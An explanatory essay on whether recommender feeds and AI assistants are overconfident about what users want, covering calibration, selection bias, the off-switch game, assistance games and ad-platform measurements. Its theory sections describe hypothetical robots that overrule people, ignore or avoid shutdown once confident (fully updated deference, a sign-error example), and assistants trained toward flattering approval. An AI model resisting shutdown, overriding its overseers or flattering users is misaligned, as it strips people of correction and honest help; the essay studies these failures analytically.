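# Are recommender systems and AI assistants overconfident about what people want? The evidence from deployment

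## What it means for a system to be confident, and right, about a preference

A recommender system is software that chooses which posts, videos or products to show each person from a collection too large for anyone to look through. An AI assistant is a program, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, that answers questions and carries out tasks in conversation. Neither has direct access to what its user wants, so both have to guess. A wrong guess does little harm if the system treats it as a guess, for instance by asking the user or trying something else, but it does more harm if the system acts as though the guess were certain. Whether deployed systems do this is an empirical question, but it is hard to state precisely because "confident", "right" and "preference" can each mean several things.

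### How the guesses arise

*Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used* (Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual stages of a recommender on a large platform: a search that needs little computation retrieves candidates, a model that needs more ranks them, and a last pass adjusts the order, for example to spread out similar items. The system makes its guess about the user at the ranking stage. X (2026), formerly Twitter, describes its ranking model in the documentation for its "For You" feed. The model takes in what a person has liked, replied to and shared, and outputs the probability of a like, a reply, a repost, a block and various other actions for each candidate post. The feed multiplies each probability by a weight, which is negative for actions such as blocking or reporting, and sorts posts by the sum. The clicks, replies, shares and viewing time that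 a platform records are usually called engagement. Each serves as a proxy signal, an observable act that a system treats as evidence of a preference. X's formula has no term for what the person wants, so the weights are the only place where that comes in.

To make an assistant, a developer first trains a language model on examples of good answers, then uses reinforcement learning. The model writes responses, reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated responses more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it, among the things these signals try to capture. The ratings often come from a reward model, a second model trained to predict people's approval of a response. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the standard recipe. People compare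 two responses, the reward model scores them r₁ and r₂, and the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)). If the first response scores one point higher, that chance is about 73%. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding ten points to both changes no prediction. These comparisons train the reward model to predict which of two answers people like better, but not whether they wanted either.

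An assistant may also keep a memory of its user. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a background process that draws on past chats to keep an updated record of facts about the user, such as being vegetarian or living near San Francisco. Such a record can become outdated. In OpenAI's illustration, a user back home from a trip asks for late takeaway food and gets a list of places open at five in the morning in Singapore. A record can also be unsupported from the start. If an assistant records that a user is vegan because she once wanted a vegan recipe for a guest, that is over-inference, a claim about a user that goes beyond what the user has revealed.

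### Three things a guess can be about

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) show how behaviour can mislead, using the example of a party guest who has nearly emptied a bowl of potato chips. A host deciding whether to refill the bowl might predict that the guest will eat the next one too, and would probably be right. But the guest may be hoping that someone moves the chips out of reach.

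"Preference" here means what a person wants, and a guess about it can be about any of three things. The first is behaviour, which is what the person will do. Economists call a preference inferred from choices a revealed preference. The second is a stated preference, which is what the person says they want when asked. The third is a considered preference, which is what the person endorses after reflection or after living with the result. For example, a guest might eat another bowl of chips, say they want "just a few more", and on reflection prefer to have none.

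The three differ in how easily anyone can check them. Platforms log behaviour. Stated preferences take a survey, such as the one in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, where Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) asked Twitter users about individual posts and whether they wanted to see posts like each one. Considered preferences, which Lazar and colleagues define as the choices people would make with adequate information, better options and enough self-control, are much harder to check because no log or survey records them directly. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) points out that serving such preferences requires applying a corrective filter to the ones people actually show, which goes beyond observation. This is a problem for critics of platforms as well as for platforms, since a designer who overrides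 clicks in the name of what users "really" want is also guessing and can also be too sure.

A system also can't infer the other two from behaviour by collecting more of it. Gabriel cites the known problem that, for any observed behaviour, a large set of possible goals would make that behaviour the best choice. The guest who emptied the bowl may love chips or may be unable to stop eating them. Yet industry has tended to judge its signals by behaviour alone. According to *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022), recommender engineers widely dropped users' own ratings because ratings predicted behaviour less well. That is a good reason if the target is behaviour, but for any other target the test was biased against ratings.

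### Right about replies, wrong about wants

A predictor is calibrated if, of all the events to which it gives probability p, about a fraction p happen (McMahan and Muralidharan, 2012, *On Calibrated Predictions for Auction Selection Mechanisms*).

Suppose a feed gives each of 1,000 posts a 30% chance of getting a reply from the user who sees it, and 300 get one. The feed is perfectly calibrated for replies. But when asked, the users say they wanted to see only 100 of the posts. If we treat the 30% as the chance that a user wants to see a post, it is three times the correct figure of 10%. The feed is then overconfident, meaning that its confidence is higher than its accuracy warrants. A system can be overconfident in the numbers it states or in how it acts, when it doesn't ask, explore or revise.

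A reply can even be mild evidence that the user did not want the post, perhaps because people answer what annoys them. Suppose 20 of the 100 wanted posts are among the 300 that drew replies, and the other 80 are among the 700 that didn't. Then users wanted about 7% of the posts they replied to and 11% of the posts they left alone. A feed that ranks by replies would tend to place wanted posts below unwanted ones, and checking the reply predictions against actual replies would not reveal the problem.

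The model estimates only the probability of a reply, and that estimate is calibrated. The overconfidence enters when the feed ranks posts by that estimate as if replies were what people wanted. A weighted total like X's is even harder to assess, because it isn't the probability of any event and so can't be checked against an observed frequency.

### Calibration without discrimination, and the reverse

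A confidence score should be calibrated, but it should also discriminate, which means being higher for right guesses than for wrong ones, whatever the exact values. Suppose there are two feeds and ten posts, three of which draw replies.

| | The 3 posts with replies | The 7 without | Calibration error | Chance that a post with a reply outscores one without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat feed | 30% | 30% | 0 points | 50% (all ties) |
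| Inflated feed | 90% | 80% | 59 points | 100% |

The calibration error, which researchers call expected calibration error, is the average gap between forecast and outcome across posts grouped by forecast, weighted by group size. The last column gives the AUROC, where ties count as half and 50% is no better than chance. The flat feed is perfectly calibrated, but its forecasts don't distinguish the posts that will draw replies from the rest. Nearly all the inflated feed's forecasts are too high, though it ranks every post correctly. *A clinician's guide for developing a prediction model* describes the same problem in medicine, with the example of a model that estimates two patients' risks at 7% and 1% when the true risks are 70% and 10%. The model ranks the patients correctly, but a clinician who acts on its estimates will undertreat both.

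The inflated feed is easier to repair, because relabelling its 80% as 0% and its 90% as 100% makes it perfect, while no relabelling helps the flat feed. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) saw something close to the flat feed's problem in a real system. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open language model, with a reward that penalised misplaced confidence in its own answers. Calibration error fell, but the model got no better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. It had shifted among a few habitual confidence values until its average confidence roughly matched its accuracy.

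### Where confidence shows, and who can see it

Confidence takes at least four forms, and outsiders have very uneven access to them.

- A predicted probability, such as a 30% chance of a reply. Companies hold these and seldom publish them. X has released code and a small demonstration model, which show how such a number arises but not what numbers real users' posts receive. When Twitter released an earlier version in 2023, CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, found key parameters, model weights and data missing.
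- The spread of a belief. Three replies to ten posts and 300 replies to 1,000 both suggest 30%, but the standard error is about 14 percentage points in the first case and 1.4 in the second. A system that keeps only the 30% has thrown this away. Outsiders can't see the spread even where one exists.
- A verbal report, as when an assistant answers "I'm 90% sure you'd like this". Anyone can ask an assistant for one. Feeds don't offer them.
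- Conduct: never asking, never trying an alternative, carrying on after a correction. Everyone can watch conduct, and it is the most ambiguous of the lot. A feed that never asks may rest on a firm estimate, or its designers may simply not have built a way to ask.

Outsiders mostly infer a feed's confidence from its behavior, but with an assistant they can also measure the confidence it reports. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) tests whether reported confidence matches behavior, using five small models from the Qwen2.5 family on factual and mathematical questions. Asked to rate their confidence from 0 to 100, the models stated 90 or higher in 13,121 of 15,000 cases. In a separate version of each question, the models could either pass or answer, gaining one point if right and losing two if wrong.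 They passed on 26.8% of the questions where they had stated 90 or higher. Across all questions, the stated number and the decision to answer were essentially uncorrelated (−0.07, where 1 is perfect agreement).

These models are small and well behind the current ones, and the questions had checkable answers, which questions about a user's wants often don't. Still, confidence probably doesn't become easier to interpret when the answer is harder to check. When an assistant says it is 90% sure about a user's taste, that figure needs its own test before anyone treats it as a measure of how the assistant will act.

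### When the guess changes the evidence

Unlike a weather forecast, which doesn't change the weather, a recommender's prediction decides what the user sees, and so what data the recommender learns from next. McMahan and Muralidharan use two imaginary advertisements to show how this feedback loop can make calibration impossible. One gets clicks 70% of the time and the other 10%, but the system gives both the same estimate, and the first advertiser bids more. When the estimate is high, both advertisements run, and the observed click rate is 40%. The system lowers its estimate to 40%, but then only the first advertiser's bid is high enough for its advertisement to run, and the observed rate rises to 70%. When the system raises its estimate to 70%, both run again, and the cycle repeats forever.

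A feed selects the posts with the highest scores, and because scores are noisy, the selected ones tend to be too high even without a feedback loop. If 1,000 posts each have a true 30% chance of a reply, and the estimates are normally distributed around that figure with a standard deviation of five percentage points, the ten highest estimates will average about 43%. Those ten posts will still draw replies 30% of the time. Statisticians call this maximization bias.

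What people want also changes over time, which is called preference drift whether or not the system caused it. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) observes that when predictions improve, it is hard to tell whether the system has learned about its users, the users have changed, or the system has taught them to behave in ways that suit its objective. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that interaction partly constructs preferences, so there is no fixed preference for the system to be right about. That claim seems about right for someone's taste in political commentary but too strong for a vegetarian asking for dinner ideas.

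With assistants, the counterpart of the unwanted reply is sycophancy, meaning agreement or praise that the facts or the user's own interests do not warrant. OpenAI counts validating a user's doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions as sycophancy. A user may give such an answer a thumbs-up and regret it later, but the training data includes only the thumbs-up.

### Why deference depends on the answer

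Deference means letting a person decide, correct or stop an action instead of acting on one's own estimate. One family of proposals for safe AI bases deference on uncertainty: a system that is unsure what people want has a reason to let them step in, because it can learn from what they do. A simple model called the off-switch game makes this precise. The reason weakens as the system grows surer, which is fine if it grows surer only where it is right. If its confidence exceeds its accuracy, it will discount the corrections it most needs. Good calibration about behaviour doesn't prevent this, since a system can be rightly certain that the guest will eat the chips and treat that as certainty about what the guest wants. Discrimination matters as much as calibration, because someone has to decide which choices go back to the person. Under a rule of "ask whenever confidence is below 50%", the flat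 feed in the table would ask about all ten posts, and the inflated feed would ask about none.

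## Theory: why an unsure system defers and an overconfident one does not

The off-switch game is a model of a machine that works for a person and could prevent that person from switching it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses it to work out when such a machine would leave the switch alone. The players are a human and a robot, but the robot could equally be a recommender feed or an AI assistant.

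### The game

The robot is considering one action, such as booking a hotel room. The action is worth U to the human, where U may be positive or negative, and doing nothing is worth 0. The human knows U. The robot has only a probability distribution over it, and its sole aim is to do as well as possible for the human. It moves first and has three options:

- It can act at once, which yields U. Disabling the off switch counts as acting at once, because the human gets no say.
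- It can switch itself off, which yields 0.
- It can propose the action and wait. The human then either allows it, which yields U, or switches the robot off, which yields 0.

Without the human's help, the robot does best by acting if E[U], the average value it expects from acting, is positive, and by switching itself off otherwise. That is worth max(E[U], 0). If it waits, and the human allows good actions and stops bad ones, the result is U when U is positive and 0 otherwise, so waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)]. Waiting is worth at least as much as deciding alone, because max(U, 0) is never below U or 0.

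The difference between the two values, written Δ, is the robot's incentive to wait. When E[U] is positive, Δ equals the harm the robot expects the human to prevent, which is the probability that the action is harmful multiplied by the average harm if it is. If the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad, Δ is above zero and waiting is the best move.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) retells an example from Stuart Russell, who helped devise the off-switch game. Rob, an AI assistant, could book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking is worth between −40 and 60 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks first, there is a 60% chance that Alice says yes, and the booking is then worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18. If the range is instead −10 to 90, Rob is 90% sure that she would like the hotel.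 Booking at once is then worth 40 on average and asking is worth 40.5, so Rob should still ask, but the advantage is small.

This argument requires the human's choice to be correlated with U. If the human decided at random whether to switch the robot off, waiting would never beat the better of the other two options.

### Why asking is a way of learning

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their result to the statistician I. J. Good's 1967 theorem about the value of information. Under certain assumptions, free information never makes a decision worse on average, because the decision-maker can always ignore it. In the off-switch game, the human's yes or no is information about whether U is positive, but a robot that is already sure whether U is positive expects to learn nothing from it.

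*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), by the same four authors, defines the larger family of games to which this one belongs. In ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, a robot infers a person's goals by watching the person act alone. In the cooperative version, the human and the robot both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows at the start what it is, so the human has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn and to ask. Researchers now usually call such models assistance games.

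The formal definition in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) lists the possible states of the world, the actions open to each player, the rule for how actions change the state, the possible objectives, and a reward that depends on all of these. It also includes a probability distribution over the starting state and the objective, and a discount on later rewards. The robot's actions can change the state of the world but not the objective, so the model cannot represent preference drift.

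In an assistance game, an agent has a reason to defer only if the human can reduce the agent's uncertainty about its reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that one that can learn nothing more about its reward behaves exactly as if the average of its guesses were the truth.

### What overconfidence costs

Suppose the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Then E[max(U, 0)] = μΦ(μ/σ) + σφ(μ/σ), where φ is the height of the standard normal curve at a point and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of that point. Suppose also that μ = 1 and the correct σ is 2, but an overconfident robot uses σ = 0.5. Asking takes up the human's time, which reduces utility by 0.05.

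| | Correct belief (σ = 2) | Overconfident belief (σ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the action is harmful | 31% | 2% |
| Value of acting at once | 1 | 1 |
| Value of asking, before the cost | 1.396 | 1.004 |
| Gain from asking, before the cost | 0.396 | 0.004 |
| Gain from asking, after the cost | 0.346 | −0.046 |
| Best move | Ask | Act |

The overconfident robot acts when it should ask, and loses about 0.35 per decision. Its best guess about U is right, and its only error is that it underestimates how far off that guess might be. A test of whether its estimates are right on average would not detect this error.

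A system could make this mistake by counting the same evidence many times. Sixteen independent observations would cut the standard error from 2 to 0.5. But if the sixteen are one observation repeated, as when one mood produces sixteen clicks, the correct standard error is still 2.

The opposite mistake loses much less in this example. A robot that believes the standard deviation is 2 when it is really 0.5 will ask needlessly and lose 0.046. The loss from needless asking can never exceed the penalty for asking, while the loss from failing to ask has no such limit. But in simulations where the robot saw a noisy signal of what the human wanted, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty was correct, and that extra uncertainty reduced that value more when the robot had more actions to choose from. They conclude that an overconfident agent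 "will be difficult to correct" and an underconfident one will be ineffective.

Whether the robot asks also depends on the stakes. If asking reduces the payoff by 0.05, a robot with a mean of 1 asks only if it believes the standard deviation is above about 0.85. But if the stakes are a hundred times larger and the reduction is still 0.05, even the overconfident robot expects a gain of about 0.42 before that reduction, and asks. Therefore, when the human is well informed, overconfidence causes most of its harm in small decisions, which feeds make in enormous numbers.

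*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* examines three assumptions behind the original result: that the game happens once, that the human is rational and that giving feedback takes the human no time or effort. (CIRL stands for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, and a corrigible system lets people correct it or shut it down.) Minor changes to these assumptions can produce robots that don't defer. The original result may still point to behaviour that is nearly corrigible and protects against the worst outcomes, which fits the arithmetic above.

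### A human who makes mistakes

People sometimes stop good actions and allow bad ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The toddler should not have an off switch, because the car's task is clear and the toddler is a poor judge of how well the car is doing it.

*On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) reduces the problem to two probabilities: that the human acts rationally, and that the human prefers the action to shutdown. If wrongly acting and wrongly shutting down are equally bad, the robot should defer when the human is more likely than the robot to choose correctly. An overconfident robot overestimates its own chance of choosing correctly.

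When some mistakes are worse than others, the comparison must also include how bad they are. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) allows any probability distribution for the robot's belief about U and any pattern of human error. The robot's best choice then depends on five numbers: the probability that U is positive, its average when positive, its average when negative, and the probability that the human chooses correctly in each case. The robot should wait rather than act when the harm it expects the human to prevent exceeds the benefit it expects the human to block by mistake.

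Suppose the human in the example above gives the wrong answer with probability p, and ignore the time and effort of asking. Waiting is worth 1.396(1 − p) − 0.396p, so the robot with the correct belief should defer to anyone who errs less than about 22% of the time. By the same calculation, the overconfident robot would defer only to someone who errs less than about 0.4% of the time, and few people are that reliable.

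The overconfident robot would also misread an objection if it heard one. If the human errs one time in ten and has just said no, a robot with the correct belief would put the chance that the action is harmful at 80%. The overconfident robot puts it at 17% and concludes that the human has probably made a mistake.

Higher stakes don't rescue this robot if people err at a fixed rate, because gains and losses grow together. They may help if people are more careful when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume something like this: their human allows the action with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β)), so errors become rarer as U moves away from zero, and a larger β means a less reliable human. With a normal belief, they show that

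Δ = σ² × S − |μ| × C,

where S measures how steeply the human's chance of allowing the action rises with U, and C is the chance that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The robot's uncertainty enters through σ², which is sixteen times smaller for the overconfident robot than for the correct one. A robot with no uncertainty at all defers only to a human who never errs.

Neth argues that the off-switch game does not guarantee deference, because Alice might misspeak, lie or deceive herself about what she wants. In the version where Rob is 90% sure that Alice would like the hotel, Rob should stop asking once the chance of a misleading answer exceeds about 1.2%. For any error rate above zero, there is some level of confidence at which Rob stops deferring.

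Neth accepts that Rob is right to trust its own judgement if Alice really is less reliable and Rob's starting beliefs are reasonable. But the game was attractive because designers can't write down people's preferences correctly, and they are no more likely to write down the correct probability distribution over those preferences. This seems right, and it means uncertainty makes deference likely under good conditions but doesn't guarantee it.

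Neth also separates deferring from learning. If 2% of Alice's answers are misleading, Rob expects to do slightly worse by deferring than by booking at once. Rob would lose nothing by hearing her answer if free to ignore it, but would then book the hotel whatever she said. So an assistant that asks a question may not be deferring. Good's theorem on the value of learning also covers only agents that maximise expected value and are certain they will update their beliefs by the rules of probability. Agents that give extra weight to the worst case are sometimes better off, by their own standards, turning down free information.

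### Systems that keep only their best guess

In the games so far, the robot starts with a belief about U. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025), it learns that belief from data. In the paper's running example, the robot learns how much butter someone likes in a risotto. The person compares pairs of recipes, and the robot fits a curve of how much the person would enjoy each amount, with a band of uncertainty around it. The robot then proposes a new recipe and decides whether to wait for approval.

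If a person's choices are imperfect, a robot with no uncertainty provably never does best by deferring. If communication carries a penalty, such a robot won't defer even to a person who chooses perfectly. The first result still holds when the person's choices are imperfect because they can't tell similar recipes apart.

They then simulated 1,000 people's tastes, gave the robot 30 noisy comparisons from each person, and tried four ways of estimating those tastes. One kept only the single most probable curve, which they liken to using an ordinary neural network. With no estimate of its own uncertainty, that robot never deferred. The other three methods represented uncertainty with varying accuracy but led to similar decisions, so in this setting a rough estimate of uncertainty was nearly as good as an exact one.

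This matters for assistants because a standard reward model also keeps only one score for each response. The probabilities it derives from those scores describe how much people's choices vary, not how unsure the model is about the scores. However, the simulation illustrates a theorem and doesn't measure any deployed product. A real assistant might ask before every purchase simply because its developer wrote a rule requiring it, in which case it would keep asking even if it were overconfident about what the user wants.

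### A wrong model of what the human cares about

A robot can also be unsure about the wrong things. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) study a robot that receives a series of orders and may disobey them. Each action has several features, and the human's preferences are a set of weights on those features. The robot estimates the weights from past orders, then takes the action that scores best under that estimate. Its obedience is the probability that it follows an order, and its autonomy advantage is how much better it does than a robot that follows every order.

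If the robot's model is right and the human is imperfect, some disobedience benefits the human. In the simulations, which used ten actions and ten features, the robot became less obedient as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were best for the human. But when the robot's model lacked features that the human cared about, it was less obedient than it should have been, and sometimes did worse than a blindly obedient robot.

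Suppose Rob's model of hotels includes price and distance but not noise. Alice keeps choosing quiet hotels that are expensive and far away. No sensible weights on price and distance explain this, so Rob treats her choices as errors. More such choices make Rob more certain of its weights and more likely to overrule her, without improving its estimate of what she wants.

Extra features instead made the robot obey more than it needed to at first, but it still eventually learned the right weights. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend giving a robot too complex a model rather than too simple a one. They also propose a check for missing features. For a trial period, the robot follows every order and checks whether an estimate based on that order alone would have led it to the same action. With the right features, the actions should nearly always match. If they often don't, the robot stays obedient.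 With a trial period of ten orders, this robot did better than one without the check when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, describes errors that are harder to catch. In one example, a safe action is worth 1 and a risky action is worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability, depending on something only the human knows. There is also a 10% chance that a programmer's sign error makes the robot compute the −50 as +54. A robot with this error computes the risky action's value as either 2 or 54, both better than 1, so nothing the human says about her preferences can change its choice. In 5% of all cases the result is a loss of 50, which lowers the average by 2.5, more than the 2 that the best possible outcome is worth.

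Carey adds a shutdown option, but the faulty robot ignores it because it calculates that shutting down scores worse than carrying on. The robot's uncertainty is perfectly calibrated where it has any, but it is wrong about something it treats as certain. The original theorems don't apply because they require the robot to have the correct beliefs given the evidence.

The check from *Should Robots be Obedient?* can fail in a similar way. Carey imagines a robot that can't tell a good action from a bad one and records both under the same label. It predicts the human's orders perfectly, passes the check, and then always performs the bad action.

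Hard-coding the robot to obey a shutdown order fixes the problem in Carey's example. The human orders the safe action, then orders a shutdown if the robot takes the risky one, for an average gain of 0.9. But the problem returns if the robot can find a route that avoids the shutdown order. Carey argues for a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately, inside a system with no incentive to remove or evade it. The module would not fix the system's other errors, but people could stop the system even when its own calculations favored continuing.

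### When each side has private information

The original game gives the human all the relevant knowledge. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) lets each side know something the other doesn't. In its main example, a user wants to delete files with an assistant's help. Only the user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the code it has obtained is legacy code, which works on 1.0, or modern code, which works on 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely.

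| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0, for fear of a crash, and to agree on version 2.0. The average result is 1. If the assistant instead runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the average is 1.75, because legacy code now runs on version 1.0, where it works. Here a fully rational user is better off with an assistant that sometimes doesn't ask. The assistant runs legacy code without asking because it knows that this code can do little harm, not because it is overconfident. The user can't see which kind of code the assistant has.

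The assistant can always defer without loss if the human knows everything it knows, and it never needs to defer if it knows everything the human knows. When neither knows everything the other does, giving the human more information can make the best assistant defer less. Garber and colleagues show this in a variant with three versions of the operating system. When the human learns the full version number instead of just its first digit, the average result rises from 1 to 4/3, and the assistant asks about only one of the two kinds of code instead of both.

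This makes it harder to infer overconfidence from a system's behavior. A feed has this kind of private information because it has scored many posts that its user will never see. Not asking the user is therefore weak evidence of overconfidence. An observer also needs to know whether asking would have led to a better choice.

### Does the reason to defer fade as the system learns?

Since Δ shrinks as the robot's uncertainty shrinks, a robot that learned enough would lose its reason to defer. Critics call this the problem of fully updated deference. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes a dispute over this problem between Eliezer Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which raised the objection, and Russell's alignment group at the University of California, Berkeley, which favours assistance games.

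In this argument, the robot defers because the human knows something about U that the robot doesn't. But the robot can also learn about people in other ways, such as by watching them. Once it has learned all it can, it learns nothing new when the human objects, because its beliefs already account for people objecting to such things. It may then expect to do better by acting on its own judgement. A robot that foresees this also has a reason to avoid shutdown now, so that it can finish learning and act on what it has learned.

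Being unsure about a detail is no protection if the robot has the main point wrong. In Astral Codex Ten's illustration, an AI that is supposed to serve human preferences plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour, but is unsure which colour that is.

One reply is that a system could reasonably stop deferring if it really knew what people wanted and when they were mistaken. On this view, the danger comes from starting beliefs that rule out the truth, or from faulty learning, which would threaten any approach to safety. The critics respond that people wanted an off switch in case the learning went wrong, and uncertainty can't provide that protection if it produces deference only when the learning goes right. The critics' argument seems stronger, and Carey's sign error is a small example of what they fear.

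Another reply is that full updating is a long way off. Until then, systems will still have some uncertainty, and designers can keep improving their models of people as the systems become more capable. Assistance games would then be a stopgap, but could still be valuable. Some uncertainty may also remain no matter how long a system observes a person. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes an "inference ceiling", which arises when every action that is best for one goal is also best for another. If the two goals share a single best action, seeing a perfectly rational person take it doesn't change the robot's relative odds of the two goals.

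The ceiling helps only in some cases. If the person would give the same yes or no under both goals, asking teaches the robot nothing either, and it has no reason to wait. A robot keeps deferring only while it has uncertainty that a correction could resolve and that other evidence hasn't.

The objection also applies to present systems, though none of them has learned everything about its users. A confident system can stop deferring even if it isn't fully informed. The robot with the right features became more accurate as it became less obedient. The theory can't establish whether real systems do the same, so that question requires evidence.

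### Commands, approval and preferences

Suppose Alice tells her assistant to book the Grand, a hotel she remembers fondly. The assistant knows there is now a building site next door.

An assistant that defers to Alice's commands books the Grand. One that defers to her approval predicts what she will say yes to, tells her that the Grand is a wonderful choice, and books it when she confirms. One that defers to her preference mentions the building site and then lets her decide. Alice could have called off the booking in all three cases, and the second assistant even asked her to confirm it, but only the third used what it knew to help her get what she wanted.

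In the original off-switch game, the human approves an action exactly when U is positive, so approval always matches preference. The robot's payoff is U, and approval is only evidence about it. Training an assistant on people's ratings makes approval the goal. The assistant then has a reason to choose or describe its proposals so that people say yes, even if it is well calibrated about approval. Garber and colleagues cite earlier research showing that such training can favour work that looks good but has hidden flaws when raters can't see everything. An assistant that flatters people therefore defers to their approval but may not defer to their preferences. Whether people actually favour flattering answers has to be tested experimentally.

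A system that always defers to commands will follow some that it shouldn't. Milli and colleagues point out that a self-driving car should let its owner take over in the snow but shouldn't let a child switch it to manual driving by accident. Still, commands have the advantage that anyone can check whether a system followed them. That makes them a good basis for stopping a system, when the worry is that its estimates are wrong, but a poorer basis for deciding what else it should do.

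Even a system that defers to people may get their stated preferences rather than their considered ones. The human in the game knows U when the robot asks, but Alice may not know whether she can live with the noise until she has spent a night there. Her answer beforehand is at best a well-informed stated preference.

Neth notes that Rob's proposal could also change what Alice wants, and cites Russell's worry that algorithms built to maximise engagement have an incentive to make people's preferences easier to satisfy. If a system can do that, its predictions will come true and its users will sincerely approve of the results. Asking users afterwards won't reveal the problem, because the system will already have changed their preferences.

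### Conditions to test

For uncertainty to give a system a sound reason to defer, three things have to be true of the system and its users:

- The system's uncertainty is calibrated about what people want, and not just about what they will click on or approve. Researchers can test this by comparing its confidence with what people say when asked, and with what they still endorse later. They also need to test its discrimination.
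- People's corrections carry information. People must object more often to what is bad for them than to what is good for them, and must know enough to tell the difference. The system must then change what it does, because asking and carrying on regardless is not deference.
- The system doesn't itself move the preference it is trying to learn. To test this, researchers need a comparison group that used a different system or none, ideally chosen at random.

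## Models and click data: how a recommender becomes sure of the wrong thing

A recommender can become overconfident without any fault in its code if it shows the items with the highest scores and learns from how people respond to them. Picking the highest scores favours items whose scores are too high by luck. Because the recommender learns only from the items it shows, it may never correct a wrong estimate. Simple arithmetic demonstrates both effects, and advertising platforms, which lose money when their predictions are off, have published some measurements.

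### Why the winning score is too high

Fan, Si and Zhang (2022), in *Calibration Matters*, explain maximization bias with two advertisements that each have a true click rate of 0.5. A model gives each one a score of either 0.4 or 0.6, independently and with equal probability. The average score is 0.5, so the model is unbiased about both ads. The system then shows the ad with the higher score. Both ads score 0.4 only a quarter of the time, so the winner's score averages

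¾ × 0.6 + ¼ × 0.4 = 0.55.

People still click on the winning ad half the time. The bias grows with more candidates. Among ten such ads, the winning score averages 0.5998, because at least one ad nearly always gets a 0.6.

Ads scored 0.6 get clicks half the time, and so do ads scored 0.4. The model was therefore miscalibrated before the system selected any ads, but its high and low errors cancelled out in the overall average. Selection discards most of the low scores and keeps the high ones.

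To correct the bias, Fan and colleagues pull every score toward the average, by an amount that depends on how much of the variation between scores is noise:

λ = 1 − (variance due to noise) / (total variance of the scores)

corrected score = λ × score + (1 − λ) × average score

In the example, the ads all have the same true click rate, so all the variation is noise. λ is therefore 0 and every score becomes 0.5, which is correct. If the true click rates varied as much as the noise does, λ would be 0.5 and a score of 0.7 would become 0.6. The actual method uses log-odds instead of probabilities, which keeps the results between 0 and 1. To estimate the noise, engineers train the model twice, with different random starting values and the data in a different order, and measure how much the two copies' scores differ for the same ads. This doubles the computation needed for training but adds none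 when serving ads.

They tested the method on 15 million records from Criteo, an advertising company, using a recommendation model released by Meta. Among the 2% of ads with the highest scores, the uncorrected model's average prediction was 3.23% above the observed click rate. Among the top 10% it was 3.94% above, which is like predicting 52% when the true rate is 50%. Standard calibration methods left errors of 1.6% to 2.3%. The variance adjustment alone brought the averages to about 0.4% or 0.5% below the observed rate, which is within the margin of error.

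These figures are among the few in this subject that compare stated confidence with outcomes, but their size depends partly on how the test was designed. A live system chooses from a pool with a smaller share of attractive ads than its training data, which contains only ads that were previously selected. Fan and colleagues imitated this by randomly removing test records, with higher odds of removal for ads that another model predicted people would click, so the error on a real platform could be larger or smaller.

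The adjustment never changes the order of the ads, so the system keeps showing the same ones with more accurate estimates. It also can't detect an error that both copies of the model make, and copies trained on the same clicks share any errors those clicks contain.

### When a calibrated score stops being calibrated

If a recommender's scores are calibrated, they stay calibrated when it picks the items with the highest scores. Somani, Joshi and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Lost in the Funnel* and show that calibration can fail when the system also selects on other information. Suppose 100 ads each have a 60% score for relevance to a search, and 60 of them are relevant. A filter that favours high bidders then keeps 50 ads, of which only 26 are relevant. Those 50 ads still have a score of 60%, but the correct figure is now 52%.

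In general, selection changes the average gap between outcome and score by Cov(R, A) / P(A), where R is the outcome minus the score, and A is 1 if an ad survives the filter and 0 if it doesn't. In the example, that is −0.04 / 0.5, or −8 percentage points. Recalibrating the model on all 100 ads wouldn't help, because 60% is already correct across all 100.

Somani and colleagues at Microsoft Ads found that calibration error in their own system grew between the model's output and the auction. At the model's output, the error was 1.6 percentage points in one region and 1.9 in another. Among the ads that reached the auction, it was 7.8 and 8.1 points, although the model was the same. Nearly all of the extra error came from filters that, among ads with similar scores, kept the less relevant ones.

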